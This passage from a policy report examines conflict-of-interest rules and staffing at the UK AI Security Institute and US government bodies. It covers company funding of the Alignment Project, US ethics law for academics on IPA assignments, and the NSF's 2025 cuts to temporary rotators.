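AISI also passes company money on to university researchers. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for alignment research. In February 2026 the total rose to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and Microsoft and others also joined, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business had backed the project from the start, alongside the Canadian institute, British research funders and several philanthropies. At the launch, the government put Amazon's contribution at up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. The February announcement gave no separate figures for Microsoft or Anthropic.

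OpenAI's share is about a fifth of the fund and equals about 8% of AISI's budget for one year. The money goes to outside teams, so AISI's own testers don't depend on it for their salaries. But AISI's leaders have a conflict of interest, because AISI tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models while both companies support one of its main research programmes. A director who published a damaging result might worry about losing the next contribution as well as access to the next model.

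Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have most of the control over who gets the grants. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that AISI received more than 800 applications in the first round, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. AISI researchers known as research sponsors judged the initial proposals on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. They then spent a few weeks helping the shortlisted applicants improve their plans. A separate panel assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the final decisions.

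The main published safeguards are in the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). AISI considers conflicts of interest from the first review onwards. Research sponsors cannot sit on the final panel, so nobody scores a proposal they helped to write. Applicants must declare funding from other sources and cannot spend the grant on lobbying.

But funders have a way to influence which applications are chosen. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says that each funder may score applications by its own criteria. It does not say which funders do so or how much their scores count. Funders may also set their own contract terms. AISI told applicants that any limits on publication would depend on the source of the money and the type of project, and that they should check with the funder before releasing results. A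 professor would want to know before signing whether the money came from the government or a company.

OpenAI probably had little say in the first round. It wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not influence the selection process and funded additional projects that had already passed review. Applications had closed five months before the announcement, which supports this claim. The timing doesn't rule out influence by Anthropic and Amazon, which were backers when AISI wrote the rules.

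A similar question applies to the project's advisers, who "guide the direction and research focus" of the fund, according to the UK AI Security Institute. One of them, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, was on OpenAI's board when the project began, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The government's announcement of OpenAI's contribution listed only his university post. Yoshua Bengio is another adviser, and one of the 60 grants went to LawZero, a nonprofit he founded.

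Neither fact shows that anyone acted improperly. Both connections were public, and the published rules don't give advisers a vote on grants. Still, AISI could easily address the doubt by publishing the names of the panel and board members and who stepped aside from which decisions.

The government said in February that a second round would open in the summer of 2026. The UK AI Security Institute later said in *The Alignment Project* that it had closed applications and was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

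## What do conflict-of-interest rules require of an academic on assignment, and what do they miss?

A professor on an IPA assignment is subject to the same conflict-of-interest laws as a permanent federal official, even if the university still pays the salary. Those laws are strict about shares, current pay and the finances of the professor's employer. They have much less effect on gifts to a laboratory, free model credits and students' job prospects, which are common ties between AI professors and companies.

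### The criminal rule

Section 208 of the federal criminal code bars officials from working on a government matter if they know it will affect their own finances. The finances of a spouse, minor child, business partner or employer count as the official's own, as do those of anyone with whom the official is negotiating a job. An assignee on detail is still a university employee, so the university's finances count too. A violation can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years if wilful.

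The ban covers only a "particular matter". The Office of Government Ethics' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009), a set of regulations with worked examples, defines this as a decision or action focused on specific people or on a distinct, identifiable class. A rule for meat-packing plants is a particular matter, but a change to safety rules for every employer in the country is not. By this standard, a test of one developer's model would count, but advice on a national AI strategy would not. Guidance written for the handful of companies that train frontier models probably would count, because they form a small class.

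A "financial interest" is any potential gain or loss from the government's action. Salaries, debts and job offers can count as well as investments, and the amount doesn't matter. But the effect has to be direct and predictable, meaning a close causal link and a real, not speculative, possibility of gain or loss.

The 2009 regulations let officials work on a matter involving a company if they and their immediate family own no more than $15,000 of its publicly traded stock. The limit rises to $25,000 for companies affected by the matter but not party to it, such as a rival of the developer whose model the institute is testing. Neither exemption covers stock in private companies, so even a few shares in a privately held developer could disqualify a tester.

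Officials with a conflict of interest cannot avoid the rules by giving the work to a junior colleague and supervising closely, because direct supervision counts as taking part. Approving one critical step can also count.

The regulations include an example close to the situation of many AI professors. A university researcher joins a committee that is reviewing a heart device. The company that makes the device is also paying the researcher's university to help develop a kidney dialysis machine. The researcher may take part, because the committee's verdict on the heart device will not affect the dialysis contract. If the committee were reviewing the dialysis machine, and the contract required the university to do any further tests the committee wanted, the researcher would have to stay out. Company money therefore disqualifies a researcher under section 208 only if the government's decision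 could change the amount.

### When the university's finances are at stake

Many federal decisions affect universities, so a strict reading of section 208 would keep professors on assignment away from much of the work they came to do. The Office of Government Ethics made an exception in section 2640.203(b) of its regulations. An employee on a leave of absence from a college or university may work on matters of "general applicability", which concern a whole class and have no named parties, as long as the matter affects the home university only as a member of that class.

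In one example, a Berkeley engineering professor on leave at the Defense Department is allowed to help write new rules for overseeing the department's grants, although Berkeley receives some of them, because the rules will affect every grantee alike. In another, an official on leave from a university is not allowed to help design a programme of grants for jet propulsion research, even if the competition is open to everyone, because the university is one of two or three with the facilities to win a grant.

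At CAISI, the same exemption could let a professor on leave help design a scheme that gave dozens of universities compute for testing models. It would not apply if only three universities had suitable laboratories, including the professor's own.

The exemption also doesn't cover decisions about a single university. When the Office of Government Ethics' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (1996) introduced the exemptions, one agency argued that basic research was not a particular matter. The ethics office replied that a grant to a university for such research was one. Professors can't use the exemption for decisions that would affect their own salary or tenure.

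Part-time assignees fall outside the exemption because they are not on leave. A professor who spends half the week at CAISI and the other half teaching still works for the university and has a stake in its finances. A university might describe a half-time release as partial leave, and the regulations don't define the term, but a careful ethics lawyer would probably still want a waiver before letting the professor work on rules that affect universities. Special government employees have a similar exemption, but only when they serve on a formal advisory committee. At a state university with several campuses, a professor at one campus may generally work on matters that affect only another.

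### Outside pay

Section 209 of the criminal code bars federal employees from accepting pay for their government work from anyone except the government. On its own, the ban would rule out ordinary cost-sharing, since a university that pays a fifth of an assignee's salary is paying for government work. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows these payments by letting the two institutions split the cost.

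The law is less clear about money that reaches an assignee indirectly. According to the Partnership for Public Service, foundations that want to support assignments often pay a nonprofit, which takes a fee and passes the rest to the assignee's home institution. The home institution then pays the salary, so the assignee formally receives nothing from the foundation. Critics think the foundation is the real source of the salary, and whether they are right is the main legal question behind the dispute over Eric Schmidt's money. A frontier developer that topped up a tester's pay in the same way would face much harder questions, because the tester's work could directly affect its business.

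### The impartiality rule

An official can comply with section 208 and still appear biased. The Office of Government Ethics' *Personal and business relationships* (2025), the impartiality rule for federal officials, applies when a matter involves specific parties and one of them has a "covered relationship" with the official. Such relationships include those with close relatives; the employer of a spouse, parent or child; anyone the official does business with beyond ordinary purchases; and any organisation the official has served as an employee, consultant or contractor in the past year. The official must then consider whether a reasonable person who knew the facts would question their impartiality, and if so, should stay out of the matter unless the agency decides otherwise.

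Officials worried about some other tie should use the same process. In one of the rule's examples, a Defense Department employee is testing a new jet engine, and the employee's lifelong best friend heads the division that makes it. Friendship is not a covered relationship, but the employee could reasonably decide to step aside. The example also suggests that product tests count as matters involving specific parties, which is useful for an AI institute because its tests are often voluntary and have no legal consequences.

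A tie to one company can also affect work on its competitors. In another example, an official who has offered to buy a restaurant from a property developer should expect people to question their impartiality if they evaluate a bid from the developer or one of its rivals. A professor with ties to Anthropic might therefore have difficulty testing an OpenAI model, particularly if the institute planned to compare it with an Anthropic model.

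### Disclosure, recusal and waivers

An agency can manage only the ties it knows about. The Partnership says that an assignee on detail must file a public financial report only if the post already requires one. Otherwise, the agency's ethics staff decide whether to ask for a confidential one. Some assignees could therefore start work without filing anything.

The confidential form covers the academic's assets, income, debts, outside positions, agreements about future work and personal gifts. A consulting fee from a frontier developer belongs on it, but a company's gift to a university laboratory usually doesn't, because the university is the recipient. The form also has no place for free credits that the university holds, or for where the academic's students work.

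The usual remedy is recusal, which means not taking part. Officials don't normally have to put a recusal in writing, though the impartiality rule recommends it. They can also resolve the conflict by selling the shares or giving up the outside post that causes it.

An agency can instead let the person take part. If section 208 applies, the person must fully disclose the interest, and the official who appointed them may then issue a written waiver after finding that the interest is too small to be likely to affect their work. The official must issue the waiver before the work starts, and the public can request a copy. If only the impartiality rule applies, an ethics official weighs the government's need for that person against the doubts outsiders might have. Relevant factors include how sensitive the matter is, how much discretion the person has and how hard it would be to find someone else,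 but a good reputation doesn't count in this decision or in the waiver decision.

Waivers under section 208 are better documented than authorisations under the impartiality rule. An ethics official has to put an authorisation in writing only if the employee requests it, so the public may never find out why the official allowed a professor with company ties to lead a test.

### A professor asked to test a donor's model

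In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer gave a university $200,000 last year for a professor's laboratory, which still has $30,000 of the company's model credits. The professor also earns $20,000 a year advising the company, and one of the professor's doctoral students is an intern there. CAISI asks the professor to lead the test of the company's new model.

For a full-time assignee, the consulting is the clearest problem. It creates a covered relationship, and an ethics official would probably refuse to let a paid adviser lead such a sensitive test. Stopping when the assignment begins would not solve this, because under guidance from the Office of Government Ethics, the relationship lasts for a year after the last work for the client. If the company has promised to resume the consulting afterwards, section 208 may apply too, because the professor would have an arrangement for future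 employment and the company's financial interests would count as the professor's own. A professor who expects to join CAISI would do best to stop consulting a year before.

The gift is harder to classify. Section 208 doesn't apply, because the university has already received the money and the test result cannot change the amount. The company might decline to give again after a bad result, but a second gift that nobody has promised is probably too speculative to count. The gift might also fall outside the relationships listed in the impartiality rule, because the company's financial relationship is with the university. Only the general provision about other circumstances clearly covers the gift, and that provision depends on the professor raising the matter.

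Classifying the credits also takes judgement. If the professor personally accepted the company's terms, the credits could amount to a business relationship. If the university accepted the terms, the credits look more like the gift, although the laboratory still needs them for its experiments.

The rule leaves out the internship almost entirely, because it covers the employers of an official's children but not those of an official's students. The professor may care a lot about the student's prospects, and the company could offer the student a job during the week of the test. As with the best friend in the jet-engine example, the professor may raise the tie, but otherwise nobody is likely to discover it.

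If the professor had stopped consulting more than a year earlier, the remaining ties might not prevent the professor from leading the test. An ethics official could reasonably approve the professor's role without learning about two of those ties.

If the assignment is half-time, the same rules apply, but the professor spends part of each week running the laboratory that uses the company's credits. Requesting another gift would also be more awkward, because the rule covers financial relationships that an official is seeking as well as existing ones. Whether it covered this request would again depend on whether the professor or the university made it.

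The half-time professor would also see the student regularly while knowing the results of an unpublished test. Federal law forbids disclosing the company's secrets, but the conflict rules don't require anyone to move the student to another supervisor. The professor would probably also need a waiver to work on general standards that affected universities, while a colleague on full-time leave could do that work under the exemption.

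Britain has no close equivalent of section 208. The Civil Service Code forbids officials to accept benefits that might reasonably be seen to compromise their judgement. The Civil Service Management Code requires them to declare business interests and shareholdings that they could advance through their official position, and forbids them to take decisions that could affect their private investments. The government normally requires secondees to agree to follow the Civil Service Code. Many academics at AISI have instead been temporary civil servants, so the rules apply to them directly.

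The secondee would have to declare the consulting, and a sensible manager would give the test to someone else. No fixed one-year period applies, so the manager would also have to decide how soon the secondee could work on that company's models. Whether the gift, the credits and the internship counted as interests would depend on how broadly the department defined the term. A good manager could use this discretion to deal with all of them, including any conflict involving the student, whom the American rules barely cover. A manager short of testers might find reasons to overlook them. Breaking the rules would usually end the secondment, and the public would probably not hear about it.

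| Tie | US, full-time | US, half-time | UK secondee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting fee | Caught, and for a year after it ends | Caught, and for a year after it ends | Declared; manager decides |
| Gift to laboratory | Usually escapes section 208; impartiality needs judgement | The same, with more risk if the professor seeks another | Depends on what the department asks |
| Model credits | Need judgement; the terms matter | Need judgement; the laboratory is using them | Depends on what the department asks |
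| Student's internship | Escapes unless the professor raises it | Escapes unless the professor raises it | Depends on what the department asks |
| University's interest in general rules | Exempt if all universities are affected alike | Probably needs a waiver | No automatic ban |

### After the assignment

An American assignee who led a test involving a company is banned for life from representing that company to the government about the test. The ban covers the same matter and the same parties. For two years after leaving, former officials also may not represent others to the government on matters involving specific parties that were pending under their responsibility in their final year.

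Highly paid assignees face a broader one-year ban on representing others to their old agency. The Partnership puts the threshold at 86.5% of the pay for the second-highest level of the Executive Schedule. In 2025 that pay was $225,700, so the threshold was about $195,200. A professor paid $240,000 a year would be above it, but the law exempts people acting as employees of a university, so the professor could still contact CAISI on the university's behalf.

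None of this stops the company from giving the laboratory another $200,000 one month after the professor returns. In Britain, the Business Appointment Rules can require former officials to get permission before taking outside jobs, but that requirement does not cover donations to a university.

Section 205 of the criminal code also affects professors with federal research grants during the assignment, because it bars federal employees from representing others to the government. According to the Partnership, assignees may prepare a grant application and remain listed as the lead researcher, but a colleague who doesn't work for the government must also sign it.

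### The Schmidt-funded posts

The best-known dispute about outside money began in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, funds Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), a report for the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center, drew on Politico's reporting that Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid Marc Aidinoff's salary while he worked in the office. Aidinoff later became the office's chief of staff. Politico also reported that the office's own lawyers had raised ethics concerns about its ties to Schmidt.

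More details emerged in December 2022. Schmidt Futures was a limited liability company, which cannot lend staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, but it funded the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that can. Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2022) counted at least 24 of the Federation's fellows in government posts and accused Schmidt of using them to advance his own interests. The group has faced questions about its own funders, since Oracle, a competitor of Google, confirmed in 2016 that it had paid for the group's research on Google.

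Accounts differ on how far Schmidt was responsible for this. The Washington Times (2022), summarising Politico's findings, reported that Schmidt Futures covered the salaries of the fellows in the White House. Schmidt Futures replied in its *Statement on Science Funding* that it was one of 20 contributors to the fund, that a neutral party distributed the money to several agencies according to need, and that Schmidt Futures had no control over who got a post. It also pointed out that Congress had created these assignments to bring in outside experts, often at no cost to taxpayers.

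In January 2023 Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, began a review of how federal agencies used the Act and demanded full public transparency about the arrangements. His letter to the science office described the route the money had taken, but relied on press reports for many of the facts.

Schmidt's money helped pay people who worked on science and technology in government, and he had investments in AI companies. Critics have not shown that a fellow changed a policy to benefit those investments. Their argument about the choice of fellows is stronger. The Partnership, which ran its own programme of foundation-funded assignments, says that foundations sometimes suggest people to place in government and can choose to fund work on causes they care about. This doesn't prove that Schmidt Futures did either, but it shows that a donor can shape such a programme without instructing anyone.

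The ethics rules would probably not have covered this influence. A fellow employed by the Federation would have had to avoid matters that affected its finances. The finances of the Federation's donors, and of companies in which those donors had invested, were too remote to count.

### Cruz's letters and the Buchanan assignment

In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to several agencies about AI fellows who had joined the government under the Act. He said there were reasonable concerns that the fellows were "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people". He also claimed that large AI companies were influencing the Biden administration from the inside to weaken their competitors. He named Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor whose fortune funds much of the work of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient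 Giving.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) describes how Jason Matheny, who worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, used an IPA assignment to bring in Ben Buchanan to help with AI policy. Matheny was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Buchanan ran the project on cybersecurity and AI. According to documents that the newspaper obtained under freedom of information law, Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it every month.

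Open Philanthropy gave the centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021 and was almost its only funder. In early 2021 Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. Buchanan later played an important part in restricting exports of advanced chips to China. After Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, Anthropic urged his administration to keep such controls.

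Buchanan told the newspaper that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that both Biden and Trump had used the Act to hire AI experts. The Examiner acknowledged that his ties to the centre did not mean its donors had dictated his views, and that donors often support people who already agree with them.

The documents show that Buchanan's assignment took place and that the government paid for it, unlike the Schmidt-funded posts, where private money paid the salaries. The documents do not show that Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy or Anthropic influenced what Buchanan did.

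Section 208 would hardly have applied to Buchanan. His employer was Georgetown, and chip controls had no obvious effect on the university's finances. Anthropic might have gained from weaker Chinese competitors, but Buchanan was connected to the company only indirectly, through a Georgetown donor's personal investments.

The order of events also weakens the accusation. Researchers at the Georgetown centre proposed tighter controls on chipmaking technology in 2019 and 2020, before Anthropic existed. The Biden administration announced its main chip controls in October 2022, and Anthropic sent its letter to the Trump administration more than two years later. The company was supporting an existing policy, so the letter is poor evidence that anyone designed the policy for its benefit.

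The critics still have a serious point about where the government looks for experts. Matheny recruited Buchanan from the centre he had founded, and the same philanthropy had paid for nearly all of that centre's work. Officials who hire through their own networks may hear less from people whom that donor doesn't fund, even if everyone is honest and declares everything the law requires. In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

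Cui and colleagues share some of the critics' discomfort with people who govern while employed by outside organisations, but they think general attacks on the Act could deprive agencies of experts they cannot get any other way. They have greater ethical concerns about an assignee who hands out grants than about one who does basic research. Their proposals include requiring department heads to approve certain assignments and publishing more information about assignees in senior posts. A public list of each senior assignee's salary sources would have answered some of the questions about the Schmidt posts much earlier. It would have answered few of the questions about Buchanan unless it also named the main donors to each assignee's institution.

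### What inspectors have found

The White House science office has no inspector general, the independent official who investigates a federal agency from within. This is partly why senators and journalists led the inquiries into its assignees. Inspectors general at other agencies have examined how well officials apply the same conflict-of-interest rules to outside experts.

In 2009, the health department's inspector general reported on the special government employees who served on advisory committees at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2007. It found that 97% had submitted disclosure forms with at least one omission, and that the agency had failed to identify or resolve potential conflicts for 64%. Only 3% had voted on a matter from which the rules barred them. The 97% figure measures incomplete paperwork, not the share of members with conflicts. The 64% figure is more worrying,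 because an unexamined potential conflict could be a real one.

In 2017, the inspector general of the National Science Foundation found that the agency had controls for its IPA assignees' conflicts of interest but needed to strengthen them. The Foundation is an unusually hard case because its assignees return to universities that compete for its grants. At an AI institute, the greater worry is the test results, which can matter a great deal to companies that fund its visiting professors.

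Not every review found a problem. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in 2013 that the ethics programme at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency met federal standards, even though the agency depends heavily on IPA assignees and awards large research contracts. A government body can therefore use many visiting experts and still run an adequate ethics programme.

In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined a similar problem at the Department of Homeland Security. The department had borrowed experts from national laboratories to manage research that those laboratories might carry out. Auditors wanted to know whether the experts had steered money to their own employers, but they could not establish whether anyone had broken the rules because the department had not kept good enough records of who made which decisions.

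CAISI could have the same problem, because officials generally don't have to put a recusal in writing. The Commerce Department's inspector general, whose remit includes NIST, couldn't check whether assignees had stayed out of tests of their donors' models unless CAISI had recorded all recusals and who worked on each test.

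## Do temporary assignments leave lasting expertise in government?

Good records would help agencies keep expertise as well as handle ethics. When an assignment ends, the professor leaves with most of what they learned, and the agency keeps only what its permanent staff picked up or someone wrote down. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has the longest experience with this of any agency. It relied on academics on temporary assignment for decades, then decided in 2025 to do without most of them. Its experience suggests that visitors leave lasting expertise mainly where permanent staff work directly alongside them.

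### Rotators at the NSF

The NSF had 58 people on IPA assignments in 1989. Its use of these assignments tripled between 1990 and 1997, and the number of people on them nearly doubled between 1999 and 2023, according to Cui and colleagues. By 2022 they filled 12.3% of the agency's full-time equivalent posts. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office also put their share at about 12%, and found that the number of rotators had been fairly stable since 2008.

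Rotators also ran much of the agency. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF's Use of Non-Federal Employees in Supervisory Positions* (2025) counted NSF's supervisors as of October 2024.

| Post | Rotators | Federal employees |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant director | 6 | 2 |
| Deputy assistant director | 0 | 7 |
| Division director | 18 | 18 |
| Deputy division director | 1 | 27 |
| All other supervisors | 2 | 198 |

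An assistant director headed a directorate covering a broad field such as biology or engineering. The 27 rotators in the table had 197 direct reports and 827 indirect ones, or 41% of the workforce. But nearly all the deputies were federal employees. A professor who came to run a division usually had a deputy who knew how the agency worked and would probably stay after the professor left.

The NSF's use of assignees as supervisors broke the federal guidance against letting them rate, discipline or reward staff. The NSF had some excuse, because the written guidance from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) allowed assignees to supervise federal employees until OPM corrected it in July 2022, though OPM had been informally advising agencies otherwise, as HSToday reported from a GAO study. The NSF began looking for ways to comply in the summer of 2023, and in September 2024 OPM confirmed that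 the NSF could not use assignees as supervisors. The NSF then advertised two more supervisory jobs that were open to assignees.

The rule against rotators as supervisors therefore came before the second Trump administration. The decision to get rid of most of them did not.

### The cuts of 2025

On 9 May 2025, NSF's chief management officer, Micah Cheatham, told staff in *Workforce Restructuring Actions* (2025) that the agency would reduce its temporary workforce from 368 people to a target of 70. The 368 included rotators, visiting scientists in a similar programme and federal employees on fixed terms. NSF would keep posts that supported presidential priorities in AI, biotechnology, nuclear energy, quantum science and translational science, plus some rotators in key leadership jobs.

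The NSF stopped extending or renewing temporary appointments. An IPA assignment lasts at most two years before it needs an extension, so a freeze on extensions can nearly empty a programme within that time without any dismissals.

In the *Organizational Excellence* chapter of its 2026 budget request, the NSF proposed cutting IPA posts by 77%, from 300 to 70, and federal employees by 15.5%. Rotators would go from 16% of the workforce to 5%. In the same chapter, the NSF called these assignees' expertise "essential" to shaping its research portfolio.

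The administration was also asking Congress to cut the agency's budget by 56%, and many permanent staff left. Government Executive (2025) reported that the staff union had counted nearly 600 departures between January and July 2025. In February 2026 Cheatham told the agency's governing board that it had about 1,300 people, 35% fewer than a year earlier, and that this was "too low", according to Inside Higher Ed's *NSF Plans to Boost Staffing, Halve Grant Solicitations* (2026). He said almost all the cuts had come through voluntary departures. The education research association AERA's *NSF Updates* also lists the natural end of rotators' appointments as a cause of the decline.

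A 35% fall to 1,300 implies that about 700 people had left. Federal personnel data show a loss of more than 500 in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*. Rotators probably account for much of the difference, because those on detail are not federal employees, so they would not normally appear in the data. It is unclear whether the NSF ended up with exactly 70 temporary staff.

*After restructuring, NSF wants to hire more staff but reduce solicitations* (Eos, 2026) reported that the NSF now wants to hire again, up to at least the 1,378 staff in the president's 2026 budget, so the agency had shrunk further than its own plan required.

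### Who took over from the rotators

In August 2025 the NSF created the post of directorate head and gave it to career staff. Zhang (2026), in *NSF Elevates Career Staff to Lead Directorates*, found seven of them in office the following May. All seven had been deputy assistant directors, and they had worked at the agency for between five and more than twenty years. The agency told Zhang that rotators no longer supervised any federal employees.

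The NSF provides the best evidence available that a permanent core can preserve an agency's knowledge. It took authority away from its visiting leaders within a few months, and had permanent staff who had worked alongside them ready to take over. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) also fell back on its permanent staff when its senior researchers left. But Nate Burnikell, who had managed its research unit and is now one of its two directors, is a generalist civil servant.

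The NSF kept less of the contact with current research that its visiting researchers had brought. In May 2026 only four assistant directors remained, three of them from universities, and their role was becoming more advisory. None of the four led the computing directorate, which funds much of the agency's AI research, even though AI was supposed to be one of the protected fields. The directorate had an acting assistant director in January.

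The career staff were also working with little leadership above them. The last confirmed director resigned in April 2025, and the White House dismissed the whole governing board a year later. In September 2026 Brian Stone was still signing statements, including *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026), as the official "performing the duties of the director".

### Grant review with fewer rotators

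The NSF has responded to its smaller staff partly by simplifying its work. It planned to cut the number of its calls for proposals by at least half. Cheatham argued that this would also help applicants, who would spend less time working out which of the agency's "pigeonholes" they fitted. In August 2026 the NSF issued twelve new calls worth $1.5 billion, which it described as shorter and fewer than before (FedScoop's *NSF offers $1.5 billion in foundational research funding*).

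The NSF also appears to have changed how it judges proposals. Granted AI's *NSF's Quiet Revolution* describes rules that require fewer outside reviews, make discussion among reviewers optional and leave more to the programme officer, the staff member who handles a group of proposals. The NSF reportedly attributed the changes to a shortage of programme officers in some directorates and a rise of about 20% in proposals from 2024 to 2025. Granted AI has a commercial interest in grant applicants, so it may be overstating the change by calling it a revolution.

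If the description is broadly right, the agency now relies more on each programme officer's judgement, while fewer officers come straight from a laboratory. This may not matter much in a slow-moving field. In AI, someone who left research five years ago could easily fund a proposal on a problem that newer models have already made irrelevant.

Nobody can yet say whether the loss of rotators has damaged the NSF's grant-making, or by how much, because the agency also lost permanent staff, cancelled more than a thousand existing grants and rewrote its rules at about the same time. There is also no good baseline. GAO noted in 2018 that rotators' contributions were hard to evaluate because they worked in mixed teams with permanent staff. It recommended that the NSF develop a strategy for balancing the two groups and evaluate the benefits of rotation.

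### Rotation by design at DARPA

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the military's research funder, has always expected its experts to leave. Cui and colleagues estimate that about half its staff are on IPA assignments, a figure that comes from a 2015 report.

That figure is hard to reconcile with the Defense Department's count. Federal Times' *Why aren't more agencies using the personnel mobility program* (2022) says the whole department reported only 64 assignees in fiscal 2020. DARPA alone has roughly 220 government employees. The department's count was incomplete, because it could not determine whether some of its components had any assignees. DARPA also hires people for fixed terms under other laws, and its programme managers commonly stay for three to five years, which can exceed the four-year limit on an IPA assignment. Probably about half the staff rotate, but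 many do so under laws other than the IPA.

DARPA can tolerate this turnover because of the kind of work it does. A programme manager chooses a technical problem, pays companies and universities to work on it, and leaves around the time the programme ends. The companies and universities keep the know-how, and the armed forces adopt whatever proves useful. The next manager is expected to bring a different idea, and support contractors, who often stay longer than the managers, remember how the last programme ran.

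An AI institute could run some research this way, such as a two-year project on detecting deception in models. This approach suits testing less well, because the institute does much of that work itself and has to compare this year's models with last year's. A new tester therefore can't just start again with a different idea.

### What an office gains from rotation

The obvious gain from a temporary assignment is up-to-date knowledge. A professor who arrives from an active laboratory knows which methods researchers have abandoned and which doctoral students are worth hiring, while an official who has spent ten years in government may know neither.

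Rotation also helps people start an office before anyone has agreed to fund it. The Obama White House's behavioural science team and the health research agency ARPA-H both began largely with assignees. An official whom Cui and colleagues interviewed described a plan to bring in assignees one at a time, show the agency that they were useful, and only then ask the personnel office for a whole team.

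The behavioural science team is an encouraging example. It stopped working as a White House body after the change of president in 2017, but the people who ran its experiments were based in the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing. The temporary staff had stayed long enough for a permanent office to form around them there, the Office of Evaluation Sciences. That office carried on the work and was still bringing in academics as IPA fellows in 2024.

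Former assignees can also be useful to the government. They know whom to call there, can recommend students and may come back. There is much less evidence for this than for the other two gains. The studies of NSF rotators measured how much grant money their university colleagues won after the rotators returned, which is a gain for universities. Nobody seems to have measured what the government gets from its former assignees.

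### What it loses

The most common loss is ordinary know-how. Suppose an institute has 20 testers, all on staggered two-year terms. Ten leave every year, the average tester has been there for one year, and at any time five are in their first six months and still learning the tools. If 14 of the posts were permanent and only six rotated, three visitors would leave each year, and one or two would still be learning the tools at any time. Some permanent staff would also leave, but not on a fixed date.

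New offices are more likely to lose expertise because their staff tend to start together. If all 20 people in an office began two-year terms in the same month, they could all leave at once. Shorter stays add to the problem. David Krueger spent six months at the British taskforce, which was long enough to help choose research topics but too short to see many of the projects finished.

Long projects suffer when nobody is there from start to finish. An institute might track several generations of models for five years to see whether they are getting better at hiding their intentions. No one on an IPA assignment could stay for the whole study. A successor would have the data but might not know which early results looked odd or why the team trusted them anyway.

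Temporary posts are also easy to end for political reasons, and a government can do this selectively, as it did at the NSF. Cheatham told the governing board in February 2026 that the leadership had considered which people had skills that would support the administration's priorities. It did not renew the others' appointments. AI benefited from that choice, but the social sciences may not. APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026) reported that the administration's later budget request proposed abolishing the NSF's social, behavioural and economic directorate. An AI institute needs those fields for experiments on persuasion.

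Permanent posts are a safer way to keep expertise in government, but they don't guarantee it. The American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2026) reports that federal science agencies lost more jobs in one year than in the previous two decades of steady decline. NASA's workforce fell by 24%. Many of those who left took an offer to resign, which suggests that career employees will also leave if a government makes staying unattractive enough.

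### Why agencies seldom use assignments

The NSF and DARPA are unusual. GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) examined four agencies, including the Defense and Energy departments, and found that assignees made up less than 1% of each agency's civilian workforce in any given year. GAO could not tell how many agencies across the government were using assignments to fill gaps in critical skills.

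Officials at the four agencies liked the flexible terms, simple administration and lower cost. They blamed the low numbers on poor awareness of the programme, limits on pay and reluctance to lose their own people temporarily. DARPA's officials said salary restrictions made it harder to get the people they wanted.

Assignments out of government may be the better way to build lasting expertise, so agencies' reluctance to lend people is a pity. If CAISI, the US AI institute, sent a permanent tester to a university laboratory for a year, the tester would normally have to return to government afterwards and would bring the new skills back to CAISI. But agencies told GAO that they did not want to do without someone's skills for several years, and losing one good tester for even a year would be hard on a staff as small as CAISI's. Employees who came back also faced restrictions from conflict-of-interest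 laws and intellectual property agreements.

Borrowing staff from the national laboratories can require the approval of the Secretary of Energy. The Energy Department owns the laboratories, but contractors run most of them and employ the staff, who include experts on nuclear weapons and supercomputers. The laboratories are an obvious place to find staff for an institute that tests whether AI models can help build weapons. In December 2025, the department's *Contractor Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) and Detail Assignments Approval* updated the procedure for lending laboratory employees. The Secretary must approve every assignment to the White House or Congress, regardless of its length or who pays, and any assignment to another agency if the laboratory would pay more than 20% of the cost.

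The requirement predates the December notice, which only changed how to apply. Under the requirement, a laboratory could pay exactly a fifth of an expert's costs at CAISI without asking the Secretary. If CAISI's budget were tight and the laboratory offered to pay half, the request would go to the department's personnel office for review and then to the Secretary. The rule makes some sense as a check on laboratories that might buy influence by covering staff costs, but it also means that the experts who cost CAISI the least take the longest to approve.

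### Keeping what visitors learn

The NSF's experience suggests that an institute trying to keep its visitors' knowledge should first give each visiting research leader a permanent deputy who knows the work well enough to take it over. The White House science office, by contrast, had 21 career staff in 2020 and 46 people on other arrangements, such as fellowships and details from other agencies. That may suit an office that exists to advise the current president, but an institute that must compare models over many years needs more people who stay.

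The deputy needs technical expertise. A deputy who can only manage budgets and meetings can keep a testing team going for a few months, but will struggle to explain why a model's score suddenly fell.

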